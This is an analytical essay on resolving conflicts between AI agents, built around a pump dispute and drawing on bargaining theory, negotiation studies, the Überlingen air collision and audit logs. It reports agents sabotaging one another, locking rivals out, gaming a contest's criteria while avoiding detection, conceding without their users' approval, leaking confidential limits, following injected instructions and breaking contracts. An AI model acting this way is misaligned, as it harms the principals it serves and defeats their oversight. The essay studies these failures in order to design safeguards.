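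These are large improvements, but the test favored the filter. The malicious agents had instructions to propose very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes, and they didn't know the filter existed. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. Both experiments used small models, so stronger ones may agree more often without help. Still, there is little reason to let agents improvise the procedure when they can supply the estimates and a few lines of ordinary code can count them.

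Both experiments counted any common number as a success, so neither measured whether a group chose well. Consensus protocols secure a common decision but don't ensure that it is correct. Suppose four agents estimate the pump's chance of failure at 2%, 2%, 3% and 20%, and the filter removes one estimate from each end. The remaining estimates are 2% and 3%, so every controller keeps the pump running. If the 20% came from a faulty or dishonest agent, the filter has worked as intended. But if it came from B, the only agent with today's vibration reading, the filter has removed the only estimate based on current evidence.

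## Negotiating when goals conflict

In August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of one model orders they could not all carry out. The copies had to move the same backend, the server side of an application, from Python to another programming language, but each was assigned a different language. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

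The agents had conflicting goals rather than a factual disagreement, so no test, vote or pooled estimate could have ended the conflict. They soon interpreted each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the episodes went on, and some agents disguised their code as a rival's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, which Anthropic calls passivity. An episode counted as a truce if every agent accepted a resolution. Some conflicts never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. The 98% slightly overstates how often the Mythos 5 agents avoided force, because in some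 of those episodes one agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access.

A truce could also mean that an agent abandoned its user's instruction. In many episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest application. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and conceded.

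At least two of the three orders had to fail, so it wasn't wrong for somebody to concede. But the agents settled the conflict without asking the users, none of whom had asked for the fastest language. A user might want Go because the staff already know it, in which case the tournament didn't measure what mattered to that user.

### The range in which a deal is possible

The pump dispute becomes a conflict of goals if each agent protects only its own company's money, because A would then always run the pump and B would always stop it. They can still reach a deal if the insurer pays the utility to stop the pump.

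A party's reservation value is the worst price it would accept. The utility needs at least $40,000, because stopping the pump costs it that much. The insurer, if it trusts B, would pay up to $200,000, the loss it expects while the pump runs. Any price between these limits, a range called the zone of agreement, leaves both companies better off than no deal. If the insurer's limit were below $40,000, no price would suit both companies and the pump would keep running.

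The zone doesn't determine the price. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that does. It measures each party's gain from the point where the two don't cooperate, multiplies the two gains, and selects the deal with the largest product. If the insurer pays *x*, the product is

(*x* − 40,000) × (200,000 − *x*),

which is largest halfway between the limits, at *x* = $120,000. Each company then gains $80,000.

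Nash derived this rule from three assumptions about the result:

- The parties never settle on a deal if another available deal is better for both.
- If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Removing deals that they would not have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

Utility has no natural unit, so Nash's proof begins by rescaling both parties' gains until the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party 1. No available deal can then give them a total of more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and the (1, 1) deal, weighted heavily towards (1, 1), would have a larger product. Nash next adds imaginary deals until the set is symmetrical, still with no total above 2. The first two assumptions imply that the parties choose (1, 1) from this enlarged set, and the third implies that they still choose it after the imaginary deals are removed.

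The third assumption is the most open to dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of assumptions leads to a different unique solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For the pump, both rules give $120,000. If the insurer forbids B to pay more than $130,000, Nash's price stays the same, because the ban only removes deals that the parties would not have chosen. Under the other rule, the price falls to $97,600, because the most the utility could gain is now smaller. The agreed procedure therefore has to specify which rule applies.

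Equal division also assumes equally tough bargainers. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) presents a model in which each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises the risk that the talks collapse. Two similar parties split the gain evenly, but a party that is more averse to risk gets less. A small utility that badly needs the money might settle well below $120,000.

The default outcome matters even more than the rule. So far, the pump keeps running if there is no deal. If the insurance policy let the insurer order a stop, the utility would have to buy permission to run. It would offer at most $40,000, but an insurer that trusts B would want $200,000, so the pump would stay off and the utility would bear the $40,000 loss without compensation. The pump stops under either default, but the utility ends up $120,000 worse off when the insurer can order the stop. Principals who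 choose a safe default are therefore also deciding how to divide money.

Nash considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without its consent. Any of the three migrating agents, however, could wreck the others' work. When a party can do such harm, it can improve its bargaining position by threatening to do so, and Nash's formula for the simple case no longer applies. Bargaining under that formula therefore requires access controls that keep agents out of each other's systems.

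### The price settles the action and leaves the fact open

The $120,000 deal exists only because the insurer believes B. On A's estimate of 2%, the insurer should pay at most $20,000, which is less than the utility's minimum, so no deal would be possible.

| Expected gain from a stop at $120,000 | If 2% is right | If 20% is right |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | +$80,000 | +$80,000 |
| Insurer | −$100,000 | +$80,000 |
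| Both together | −$20,000 | +$160,000 |

The utility profits either way, so its signature is not evidence about the pump. With the pump off, people also won't be able to tell the next day who was right, and the same negotiation can start again the following morning.

Payments also give the agents a reason to mislead each other. Before payment was an option, A had good reason to share the technician's report of a sensor fault, because it supported running the pump. Now the report could cost the utility $80,000 by persuading the insurer that no stop is needed. B has the opposite incentive, because pretending to believe 8% would lower the insurer's apparent limit to $80,000 and the price to $60,000. Each agent gains by making the other's estimate seem more accurate than it believes that estimate to be. The agents should therefore file their evidence and estimates in the shared record before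 anyone mentions a payment.

Testing is still useful in a negotiation, because facts that no longer affect the action can affect who pays for it and how much. One negative result from the technician's meter would leave B at 11% and still in favour of stopping, but it would lower the midpoint price from $120,000 to $75,000.

### Bargaining between parties with different beliefs

A difference of belief can also make a deal more attractive, because the parties can bet on it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with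 20 from an even split.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. John Harsanyi proved that when principals share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell prove that this fails when beliefs differ. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the cake bet, and any policy it follows instead is worse than the bet for at least one of the two principals, by that person's own estimate.

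Their general result is a rule for how the weights must change. At each step, the robot multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal's beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed. This shifts priority towards whoever predicted the observations better. The robot uses Alice's beliefs to judge how good an action is for Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge how good it is for Bob.

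Suppose the utility and the insurer hand several similar pumps to one shared controller, with equal weights and no side payments. If a pump fails, the weights go from 1 to 1 to

(1 × 0.02) to (1 × 0.20) = 1 to 10,

because B gave the failure ten times the probability that A did. A day without a failure shifts them the other way, but only slightly, to 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1.

This has odd effects on the pumps. Only the insurer loses money in a failure, so the controller uses B's estimate for that loss. At equal weights, it stops a pump if B's estimate is above 4%, regardless of A's estimate. After one failure, the insurer's money counts ten times as much and the threshold falls to 0.4%. If eight days passed without a failure instead, and neither agent changed its daily estimate, the threshold would be just over 20% and the controller would let a pump run against B's advice. Pooling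 would give a better forecaster's estimate more influence, whereas this method gives the forecaster's principal more influence over decisions, even those to which the forecast is irrelevant.

Critch and Russell attach two conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The principals must know each other's beliefs when they set up the arrangement and must have finished learning from them, so that further discussion won't remove their remaining disagreement. The loser of the bet must also accept the result. Once everybody has seen that the cake is red, Bob has nothing to gain from the agreement and would like to renegotiate.

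### Unanimity that rests on contradictory beliefs

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that unanimous agreement deserves less respect than it seems to when people agree for conflicting reasons. Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a small, poor country and a rich neighbour. One group in the small country believes the bridge will end the country's old way of life, and wants that to happen. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and believe the bridge will only make life slightly more convenient. Everybody therefore favours the bridge. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because the groups disagree about both the consequences and their value, and the two disagreements cancel out. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives a more alarming case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

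Mongin argues that an outside observer, such as the organisation that would pay for the bridge, can't treat the unanimous vote as a reason to build it, because the voters' reasons contradict each other. He doesn't conclude that the bridge is a bad idea. In the standard theory of rational choice, two people who assign different probabilities to events and have opposed preferences over some pair of outcomes will reach infinitely many agreements of this kind.

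This objection mostly doesn't apply to the plain $120,000 deal, because the utility's reason for signing doesn't depend on how likely a failure is. It would apply to a cleverer deal in which the payment depends on whether the vibration reading was real. Suppose only a test with the pump switched off can show whether it was. A puts the chance that the reading was real at 5%, and B puts it at 95%. The insurer offers to pay nothing if the reading was real and $150,000 if it was a false alarm.

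A estimates that the utility will receive $142,500 on average, for a gain of $102,500. B estimates that the insurer will pay only $7,500 on average to avoid an expected loss of $200,000, for a gain of $192,500. Both prefer this to the plain deal. But the gains they expect add up to $295,000, which is more than the stop can be worth, because each company is counting on money it expects to take from the other. Stopping is worth $170,000 to the two companies together if the reading was real, and they lose $30,000 between them if it was false.

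Two companies that can afford to lose may still make such a bet. One advantage is that the insurer's offer is evidence that it believes B, since it would never offer these terms if it secretly shared A's view. The objection becomes serious when other people bear the consequences, as the pump's customers do if their water stops. A regulator reviewing the deal shouldn't treat each company's agreement as a separate reason to approve it.

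Mongin considers a remedy in which unanimous preferences bind an observer only when the people also agree on the probabilities and on the value of the outcomes. Without one, an observer who must obey the usual axioms of rational choice and respect every unanimous preference ends up copying one person's probabilities or one person's values. Under a stricter version of these requirements, no consistent rule exists. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a related family of impossibility theorems to the same cancelling of disagreements.

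Mongin shows that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, put it back, and privately tell an observer whether they think the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Each expects the other to have drawn black, so each says "odd" only after drawing white. If both say "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white and the total is even. The observer should therefore reject their unanimous judgement because of what it reveals about the evidence behind it.

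### Private limits and a rule-based arbiter

Nash assumed that each party knows the other's preferences, but real negotiators hide their limits so that the other side can't exploit them. If A learned that the insurer would pay up to $200,000, A could hold out for $199,000.

Cognizant, an IT services company, has built a demonstration in which a program sets the price without revealing either limit. As Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes it, AI agents look for products and discuss them, but any price they mention is only information. To make a binding deal, the buyer's side files a fixed mandate with a private spending ceiling, and the seller's software submits a sealed bid with a private floor. No language model chooses these numbers. The arbiter, which is ordinary code, lowers the ceiling to the catalogue price if that is smaller,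 and then takes the midpoint:

price = (ceiling + floor) / 2.

For a holiday package with a catalogue price of $1,050, a seller's floor of $910 and a buyer's ceiling of $1,000 give a price of $955. If the buyer's ceiling is $900 instead, the arbiter reports no agreement. The customer has to approve an offer separately before the system reserves any money. Cognizant says it keeps language models away from the numbers because the models are unpredictable and often too kind and trusting, whereas the arbiter always gives the same result for the same bids.

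The arbiter would return $120,000 for the pump, given limits of $40,000 and $200,000 and no catalogue price. Both sides could check the calculation afterwards, which they couldn't do with a price reached through a long conversation.

Cognizant itself lists several weaknesses. The formula covers only price, not matters such as timing, quality and risk. The final price can also reveal the private limits, as it does for the pump. The utility knows its own limit and the formula, so it can calculate that the insurer's limit was 2 × $120,000 − $40,000 = $200,000, and from that work out B's estimate of 20%. The next day it could claim a floor of $180,000 and collect $190,000.

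The other weakness is that a party can profit by misreporting its limit. If the insurer reports $100,000 and the utility reports its true $40,000, the price drops to $70,000. If the utility also exaggerates and reports $110,000, the arbiter finds no agreement and the companies lose a deal they valued at $160,000. A better formula can't remove this problem entirely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side is uncertain about the other's limit and a worthwhile deal isn't guaranteed to exist, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal unless an outsider subsidises it.

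A second demonstration, in Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), has a customer's agent book a room at an imaginary hotel. It restricts repeated negotiations for the same booking so that an agent can't discover the lowest price the hotel will accept by making one offer after another. Cognizant calls the arbiter a minimum viable implementation and publishes no performance measurements. It also expects that a trusted third party would have to run such arbiters, which could create a bottleneck. This would be a smaller obstacle for two companies that already share a record and a referee than for strangers on the open web.

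### How well language models negotiate

Language models can close deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

In parallel runs that didn't count, Anthropic randomly gave some people the strong model Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45, on a median price of only $12. The people with the weaker model didn't notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and companies with more at stake could behave differently, but a better model would probably still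 have an advantage. If the utility rents a stronger model than the insurer does, the price may rise above $120,000 without anyone at the insurer seeing why. A fixed formula prevents a persuasive agent from moving the midpoint, though a clever agent may still choose a better number to report.

Capability also mattered in other tests. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models with private information bargain over supply contracts and compared them with theoretically rational agents, which reach a deal within two rounds whenever one is worth having. More capable models captured more of the available gain and more often avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has models run a simulated business, no model bargained a supplier down to the supplier's cost. On a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50, 18 models scored between 0.60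 and 0.81.

Negotiators can be judged on more than price. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested whether 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, respect the duties that a human agent owes a client. The models negotiated over matters such as refunds, bills and second-hand goods. A simulated client set a limit, named some documents that the agent could share only with permission, and answered questions. In 48% of the 13,755 agreements they reached, the models breached at least one duty by accepting terms below the limit, acting without required approval or disclosing something confidential.

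The models were better at respecting their limit than at keeping it secret. They revealed it in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. In Liu's tests the other side was a script that responded to a disclosed limit by offering exactly that amount. A simple rule-based agent that bargained carefully captured 70% of the possible gain, but it captured none when it added one sentence stating its limit. The models also followed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them. Whoever writes B's messages therefore has a way of steering A if A can read them.

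These rates may be too pessimistic for the best current systems. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, reasoning was off or kept low, and the script exploited disclosures more aggressively than today's models do. Still, the best of the 17 models succeeded without any breach in only 75% of episodes, compared with 92% for the careful rule-based agent. For one model, Liu added a check in ordinary code that blocked binding steps without authority. The check removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't prevent disclosures, because it didn't read messages. Cognizant's design suggests a way to limit disclosures too. If the insurer files the $200,000 figure directly with the arbiter and B never receives it, B can't give it away. However, B might still reveal its estimate of 20%, from which A could work out the figure.

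### Authority to concede

In the tournament, the agents for Go and TypeScript gave up something only their users could give up. A mandate prevents this by stating in advance what an agent may concede. Liu's simulated client used two thresholds, and the same structure suits the pump negotiation. The utility could let A accept $60,000 or more on its own, require it to ask about offers between $40,000 and $60,000, and forbid it to accept less than $40,000. The insurer could set B's thresholds in the same way.

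The mandate should also cover concessions that don't involve money. It should specify whether A may accept a contest in place of its instructions, and who approves the criteria.

A mandate can also change during the talks. When Liu's client tightened its limit partway through, 13% of the agreements the models then reached met the old limit but not the new one. An agent may have the new figure in its context and still act on the earlier one, so the program that finalises a deal should fetch the current limit from the principal's records, not from the agent.

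### Making the deal bind

Agreeing on a price of $120,000 achieves little if the insurer refuses to pay the next morning, or if the utility takes the money and restarts the pump at midnight. Each side has to trust the other to keep the agreement after its own part is done. There is specific reason to doubt that language models will do so. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that models broke contracts when that was convenient. Instructions against this reduced the violations but often made the contracts substantially less valuable to the parties. The models also negotiated worse than a simple program that made gradual concessions, and they tended to leave out clauses about what should happen in different circumstances, although being able to include such clauses is the main benefit of writing a contract in ordinary language.

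One response is to let the agents design their own commitments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets agents negotiate contracts in forms ranging from ordinary language to formal code, and finds that they perform poorly in asymmetric settings. The pump case is also asymmetric, since one company controls the switch and the other pays for a failure, so the principals would be unwise to let A and B draft the contract themselves.

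An AI agent may exist only for a single task. *Agent Contracts* (2026) argues that punishing such an agent is useless and that the system has to enforce the terms itself, for instance by automatically ending a task that exceeds its budget. The penalty for breaking a promise should fall on the company behind the agent, which will still exist after the task ends and has money to lose.

For the pump, the insurer could deposit the $120,000 with the arbiter before the stop, and the arbiter could release $5,000 to the utility for each hour that the pump's log shows it switched off. Neither company would then have much to gain by cheating at any one moment. If the utility restarted the pump after six hours, it would keep $30,000 and lose the other $90,000. The hourly rate should follow the utility's actual costs, however. If most of the $40,000 cost of stopping comes in the first few hours, an even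 rate would leave the utility out of pocket early on, and the insurer could exploit that by demanding a lower price to continue. The arrangement still depends on a log that both companies trust, and they need someone with the power to rule if one accuses the other of cheating.

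## Fixed rules for conflicts that leave no time to talk

Two airliners whose paths cross can approach each other at more than 700 knots. After their instruments alert them, the crews have about half a minute to avoid a collision, which is too little time to compare evidence or bargain. Aviation handles such conflicts with rules that everyone accepts before take-off. The systems that apply these rules are programs with fixed logic, not language-model agents, but they settle conflicts between machines with different owners. Investigators have studied one of their failures in great detail.

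### How two aircraft pick opposite directions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is an onboard aircraft computer that works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. TCAS then calculates the time until the two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. This time is the main trigger for an alert, according to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory gives them a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb or a descent, but never a turn.

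The two aircraft need opposite advisories, since they could still collide if both climbed. Their computers arrange this as follows:

1. Before choosing a direction, each computer checks whether the other aircraft has already sent its choice.
2. If no message has arrived, the computer chooses from the aircraft's positions and speeds. It tries not to make the two paths cross, so the lower aircraft usually descends.
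3. It sends its choice as a restriction on the other aircraft. A computer that has chosen "up" leaves the other only "down".
4. A computer that receives such a restriction takes the direction still open to it. Both aircraft repeat their messages once a second until the advisory ends.

Usually one computer detects the threat slightly earlier and sends its choice to the other, which then chooses the opposite direction. If both detect it at the same moment, both may choose "up". The computer whose transponder has the higher address number then reverses its choice. The number has nothing to do with which aircraft ought to climb, but it works as a tie-break because both computers have both numbers and the numbers are never equal.

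The FAA and its partners tested the logic in millions of simulated encounters. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights with the display hidden from the pilots, so that observers could judge the advice before anyone acted on it. Safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near-collisions by more than 90%, but would also cause a few.

TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it relies on the altitude the other aircraft reports. It also depends on pilots understanding its advice. Version 7.0 used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off".

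### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working TCAS II. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigator.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
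| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory | TCAS issues a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb; the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent; the crew complies |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
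| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

The two computers had coordinated correctly. At 21:34:56 the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left

7.11 / 710 hours ≈ 36 seconds.

The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so it was advised to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The aircraft's addresses would have resolved a tie. The Boeing's address, 894012 in hexadecimal, was higher than the Tupolev's, 154F38, so the Boeing would have reversed.

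On the Tupolev, a copilot said that TCAS was advising a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew were beginning to carry out the controller's order when the advisory came. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The controller didn't know about the advisory. TCAS equipment could send advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function. He was working alone at two stations and two radio frequencies, and a faulty telephone line had delayed him. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned to another flight.

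The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. Following the controller would also have been safe if the Boeing had stayed at about 36,000 feet, because the Tupolev would have passed some 1,100 feet below it.

If a crew disobeyed an advisory, TCAS could recover by reversing the advisories to both aircraft. But version 7.0 did this only if several conditions were met, including that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, so they were still less than 100 feet apart eight seconds before the collision.

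### Which instruction comes first

The rules at the time did not make clear whether the Tupolev's crew should follow TCAS or air traffic control when the two conflicted. Their operations manual described lookout and obedience to air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but also said pilots should not delay their response to an advisory.

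ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, told pilots to use their best judgement. Its clear warning against manoeuvring contrary to TCAS was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, but that guidance had no legal force for either aircraft. None of the Tupolev's crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

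BFU named the controller's late instruction and the crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the air navigation company's night staffing. BFU held that crews must always follow a resolution advisory. Such an advisory appears only when other protections have failed, and checking it with the controller uses up the time needed to escape.

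ICAO amended its procedures in 2003 to require that crews follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The software changed more slowly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) dates a proposal for new reversal logic to 2004, and the standard for version 7.1, which contains such a change, was approved in June 2008. The new logic detects when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending because one has disobeyed its advisory. The article *TCAS II version 7.1* notes that this version is now mandatory in European airspace.

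TCAS ranks below some other alarms. Warnings about the ground or sudden wind shifts suppress its spoken alerts, and it doesn't advise a descent below 1,100 feet above the ground. Under FAA rules, once a crew reports that it is following a TCAS advisory, the controller must not contradict the advisory and is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others until the manoeuvre is over. This rule depends on the crew's report reaching the controller, which did not happen at Überlingen.

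The pump needs a similar ranking for cases where its vibration suddenly rises and the bearing could fail within a minute. The principals could agree that the pump's controller stops it whenever two independent sensors both read above the limit of 7 millimetres per second. At the agreed costs, this rule is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 25 would have been followed by a failure. The principals also have to rank the rule above orders from A, B and the control room, and the controller should notify all three when it acts. Otherwise an operator who sees the pressure fall may restart the pump in good faith.

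### Comparing drone flights before take-off

Drone operators can resolve many conflicts before takeoff. An operator works with a service supplier, a company whose software files a plan for each flight. The plan, called an operational intent, lists the volumes of airspace the drone will use and when. Suppliers share these plans when their operations are close together, according to the drone delivery company Wing (2020). They find each other's plans for an area through a shared Discovery and Synchronization Service, then exchange the details and look for overlaps.

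The standard in force is F3548-21, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability*, which the standards organisation ASTM (2022) approved in December 2021. Besides detecting conflicts, it covers monitoring whether flights keep to their plans, which matters because comparing plans is useless if drones don't follow them. It also covers auditing and failures of the shared service.

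The standard covers finding an overlap more fully than deciding who should give way. CANSO's *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived* cites ICAO's definition of this kind of service, which includes negotiating and prioritising flights. In 2020, however, Wing expected to add priority flights and negotiation between suppliers only after the first version. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2023) lists priority, preemption, negotiation and fairness as topics for the next edition, along with more freedom to allow overlaps where regulations permit them.

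If operators can't negotiate, the first to file probably keeps its volume of airspace, and later ones have to plan around it. This rule is simple and quick, but it rewards operators who reserve more airspace than they need. TCAS doesn't have this problem, because nobody gains by claiming the upward direction early.

The operating record is short. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes a field test from July 2022 to April 2023 in which six suppliers, including Wing, tried out conflict detection, monitoring and priority operations. In 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and another delivery company, Zipline, to share airspace around Dallas using such a system. Trials and early services can show that different companies' software exchanges plans correctly, but they are weaker evidence of how the rules will work when many operators want the same airspace at once.

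### Several layers instead of one rule

A fixed rule works only for conflicts that somebody foresaw. Janz and colleagues therefore recommend combining several safeguards in their draft on telecommunications networks. The first limits what agents may do, which excludes unsafe or unauthorised actions from consideration. A decision rule suited to the type of conflict then selects from the remaining actions.

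| Conflict | Suitable ways to decide |
|---|---|
| No plan can satisfy both demands | Fixed priority, or refusal and a new request |
| Two goals pull against each other | Weighted scoring, negotiation or argumentation |
| Agents compete for a limited resource | Prices, fixed shares or priority queues |
| Agents change the same device | A check before execution and a fixed order of access |
| One action has side effects on another device | Simulation, joint planning and a check afterwards |
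| A goal meets an existing setting or policy | Fixed precedence, or restating the setting as a goal |

The system then tests the chosen action on a "digital twin", a simulation of the live network. If the action passes, the system carries it out and checks the effects. If something still goes wrong, the system returns to the last configuration known to work and calls an operator.

The draft applies this to its example in which giving one network slice extra capacity made a neighbouring slice miss its delay target. All four control functions worked correctly, but the transport controller adjusted more slowly than the radio controller and the program that admits new sessions.

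Under the layered remedy, each slice would first get a delay target and a cap on its share of radio capacity. A scoring step would then weigh each slice's revenue and possible penalties, and choose one plan for both the capacity change and the new sessions. The functions would no longer act on separate decisions, which removes part of the problem. Finally, the simulation would test the plan and reject it if it harmed the neighbouring slice.

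The simulation would catch this fault only if it reproduced the delays between the controllers. A model that calculated only the final state would approve the plan, because the fault disappears once the transport controller catches up. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that digital twins vary in quality and that a rehearsal must fit the time available. TCAS had no time for a rehearsal during an encounter, so its designers ran the simulations years in advance.

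Rollback works only for reversible actions. It can restore a network's old settings but can't repair a broken bearing, so protecting the pump depends more on the limits and the rehearsal.

Janz and colleagues point to existing telecommunications standards that combine mechanisms in this way, but report no trial of the complete design. They also don't say what happens when the mechanisms conflict. Air traffic control and TCAS were both sensible safeguards, but the fatal conflict at Überlingen was between them. Layering mechanisms without ranking them can create the same problem in a network.

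### How far the lessons carry to AI agents

TCAS can settle a conflict with a short message because it has few options. Once one aircraft has chosen "up", only "down" is left for the other. Two coding agents that edit the same repository have far more options, and neither agent's plan has an obvious opposite. Their principals can narrow the options, for example by letting only one agent at a time change a file. A fixed rule can then decide who goes first, but it doesn't show whether the merged program will work.

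The tie-break by address number is acceptable in the air because both crews want the same outcome and normally lose little by climbing or descending. Between a utility and an insurer, the same rule would make one company lose every tie, so they could alternate or draw lots instead. Rules for repeated conflicts must also withstand agents that learn to exploit them. Janz and colleagues cite work finding that monitoring alone doesn't discourage cheating in such markets, but that binding commitments and competition between providers can remove the incentive to cheat.

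Both aircraft also rely on the same kind of measurement. At Überlingen, each TCAS computer had both altitudes to within about 25 feet. A and B have no agreed measurement, because they dispute the sensor reading. A fixed rule for the pump therefore has to use instruments that both companies have accepted and tested beforehand.

The United States required TCAS on larger passenger aircraft by the end of 1993, and Europe began requiring it in 2000. Agents that meet through A2A have no comparable obligation to follow a rule for conflicts. Two companies can create such an obligation by contract, but the contract doesn't bind a third party's agent that joins later.

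Even mandatory equipment did not guarantee that crews would obey, because they had to carry out the advice themselves. A language model that receives contradictory instructions is in a similar position, and Laddha and colleagues found that its choice can depend on which instruction comes first in a message. An urgent rule is safer in ordinary code between the agents and the pump's switch. If a person may override that code, the record should name whoever does. Similarly, under US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory takes on responsibility for safe separation.

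The designers of TCAS could simulate millions of encounters because a few numbers, such as distance, altitude and speed, describe each one. Nobody can list the disputes between general-purpose agents this way, so fixed rules best suit the few urgent actions whose consequences the principals can work out beforehand, such as stopping a pump.

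## Verifying what each system did

Several arrangements described so far depend on one company believing the other's records. For example, the insurer pays the utility by the hour according to the pump's log, and relies on the utility to report what happened in a rerun of agent A. Each company could gain by altering a record or misreporting a run. Each method for preventing this addresses only one of four questions.

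| Question | In the pump case | Methods | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence authentic? | Did the 09:40 reading come unaltered from the sensor's log? | Signatures, timestamps, tamper-evident logs | Whether the reading was correct |
| Was the stated computation run? | Did A's model really output 2% when given the filed evidence? | Refereed delegation, trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs | Whether the model is any good |
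| Does the conclusion follow? | Does "stop" follow from 20% and the agreed costs? | Recalculation, formal proof checkers | Whether the premises are true and mean what the parties intended |
| Is the conclusion true of the world? | Is the pump about to fail? | Physical tests, later outcomes | How far to trust the test |

### Signatures, timestamps and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called its fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint under a good hash function, so changing even one digit of a file can be expected to change its fingerprint. To sign a file, the holder of a secret key combines the key with the fingerprint, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. If the sensor signs "11 mm/s at 09:40", the insurer can't later change the 11 to 14 without being detected, and the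 utility can't claim that the insurer made the reading up.

The time in that message is only as accurate as the sensor's clock. An outside timestamping service provides better evidence. It signs a file's fingerprint together with the time it received the fingerprint, which proves that the file existed by then, though the file could be much older. A relies on a technician's report from three weeks ago. If the utility had the report stamped that day, the insurer can be sure that nobody wrote it this morning to win the argument.

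Signatures on single entries don't reveal that an entry is missing. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone alters or deletes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. If the insurer saves the latest fingerprint every hour, the utility can't rewrite anything older without the insurer being able to prove it. A Merkle tree makes large logs easier to check. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that a given entry belongs under the root.

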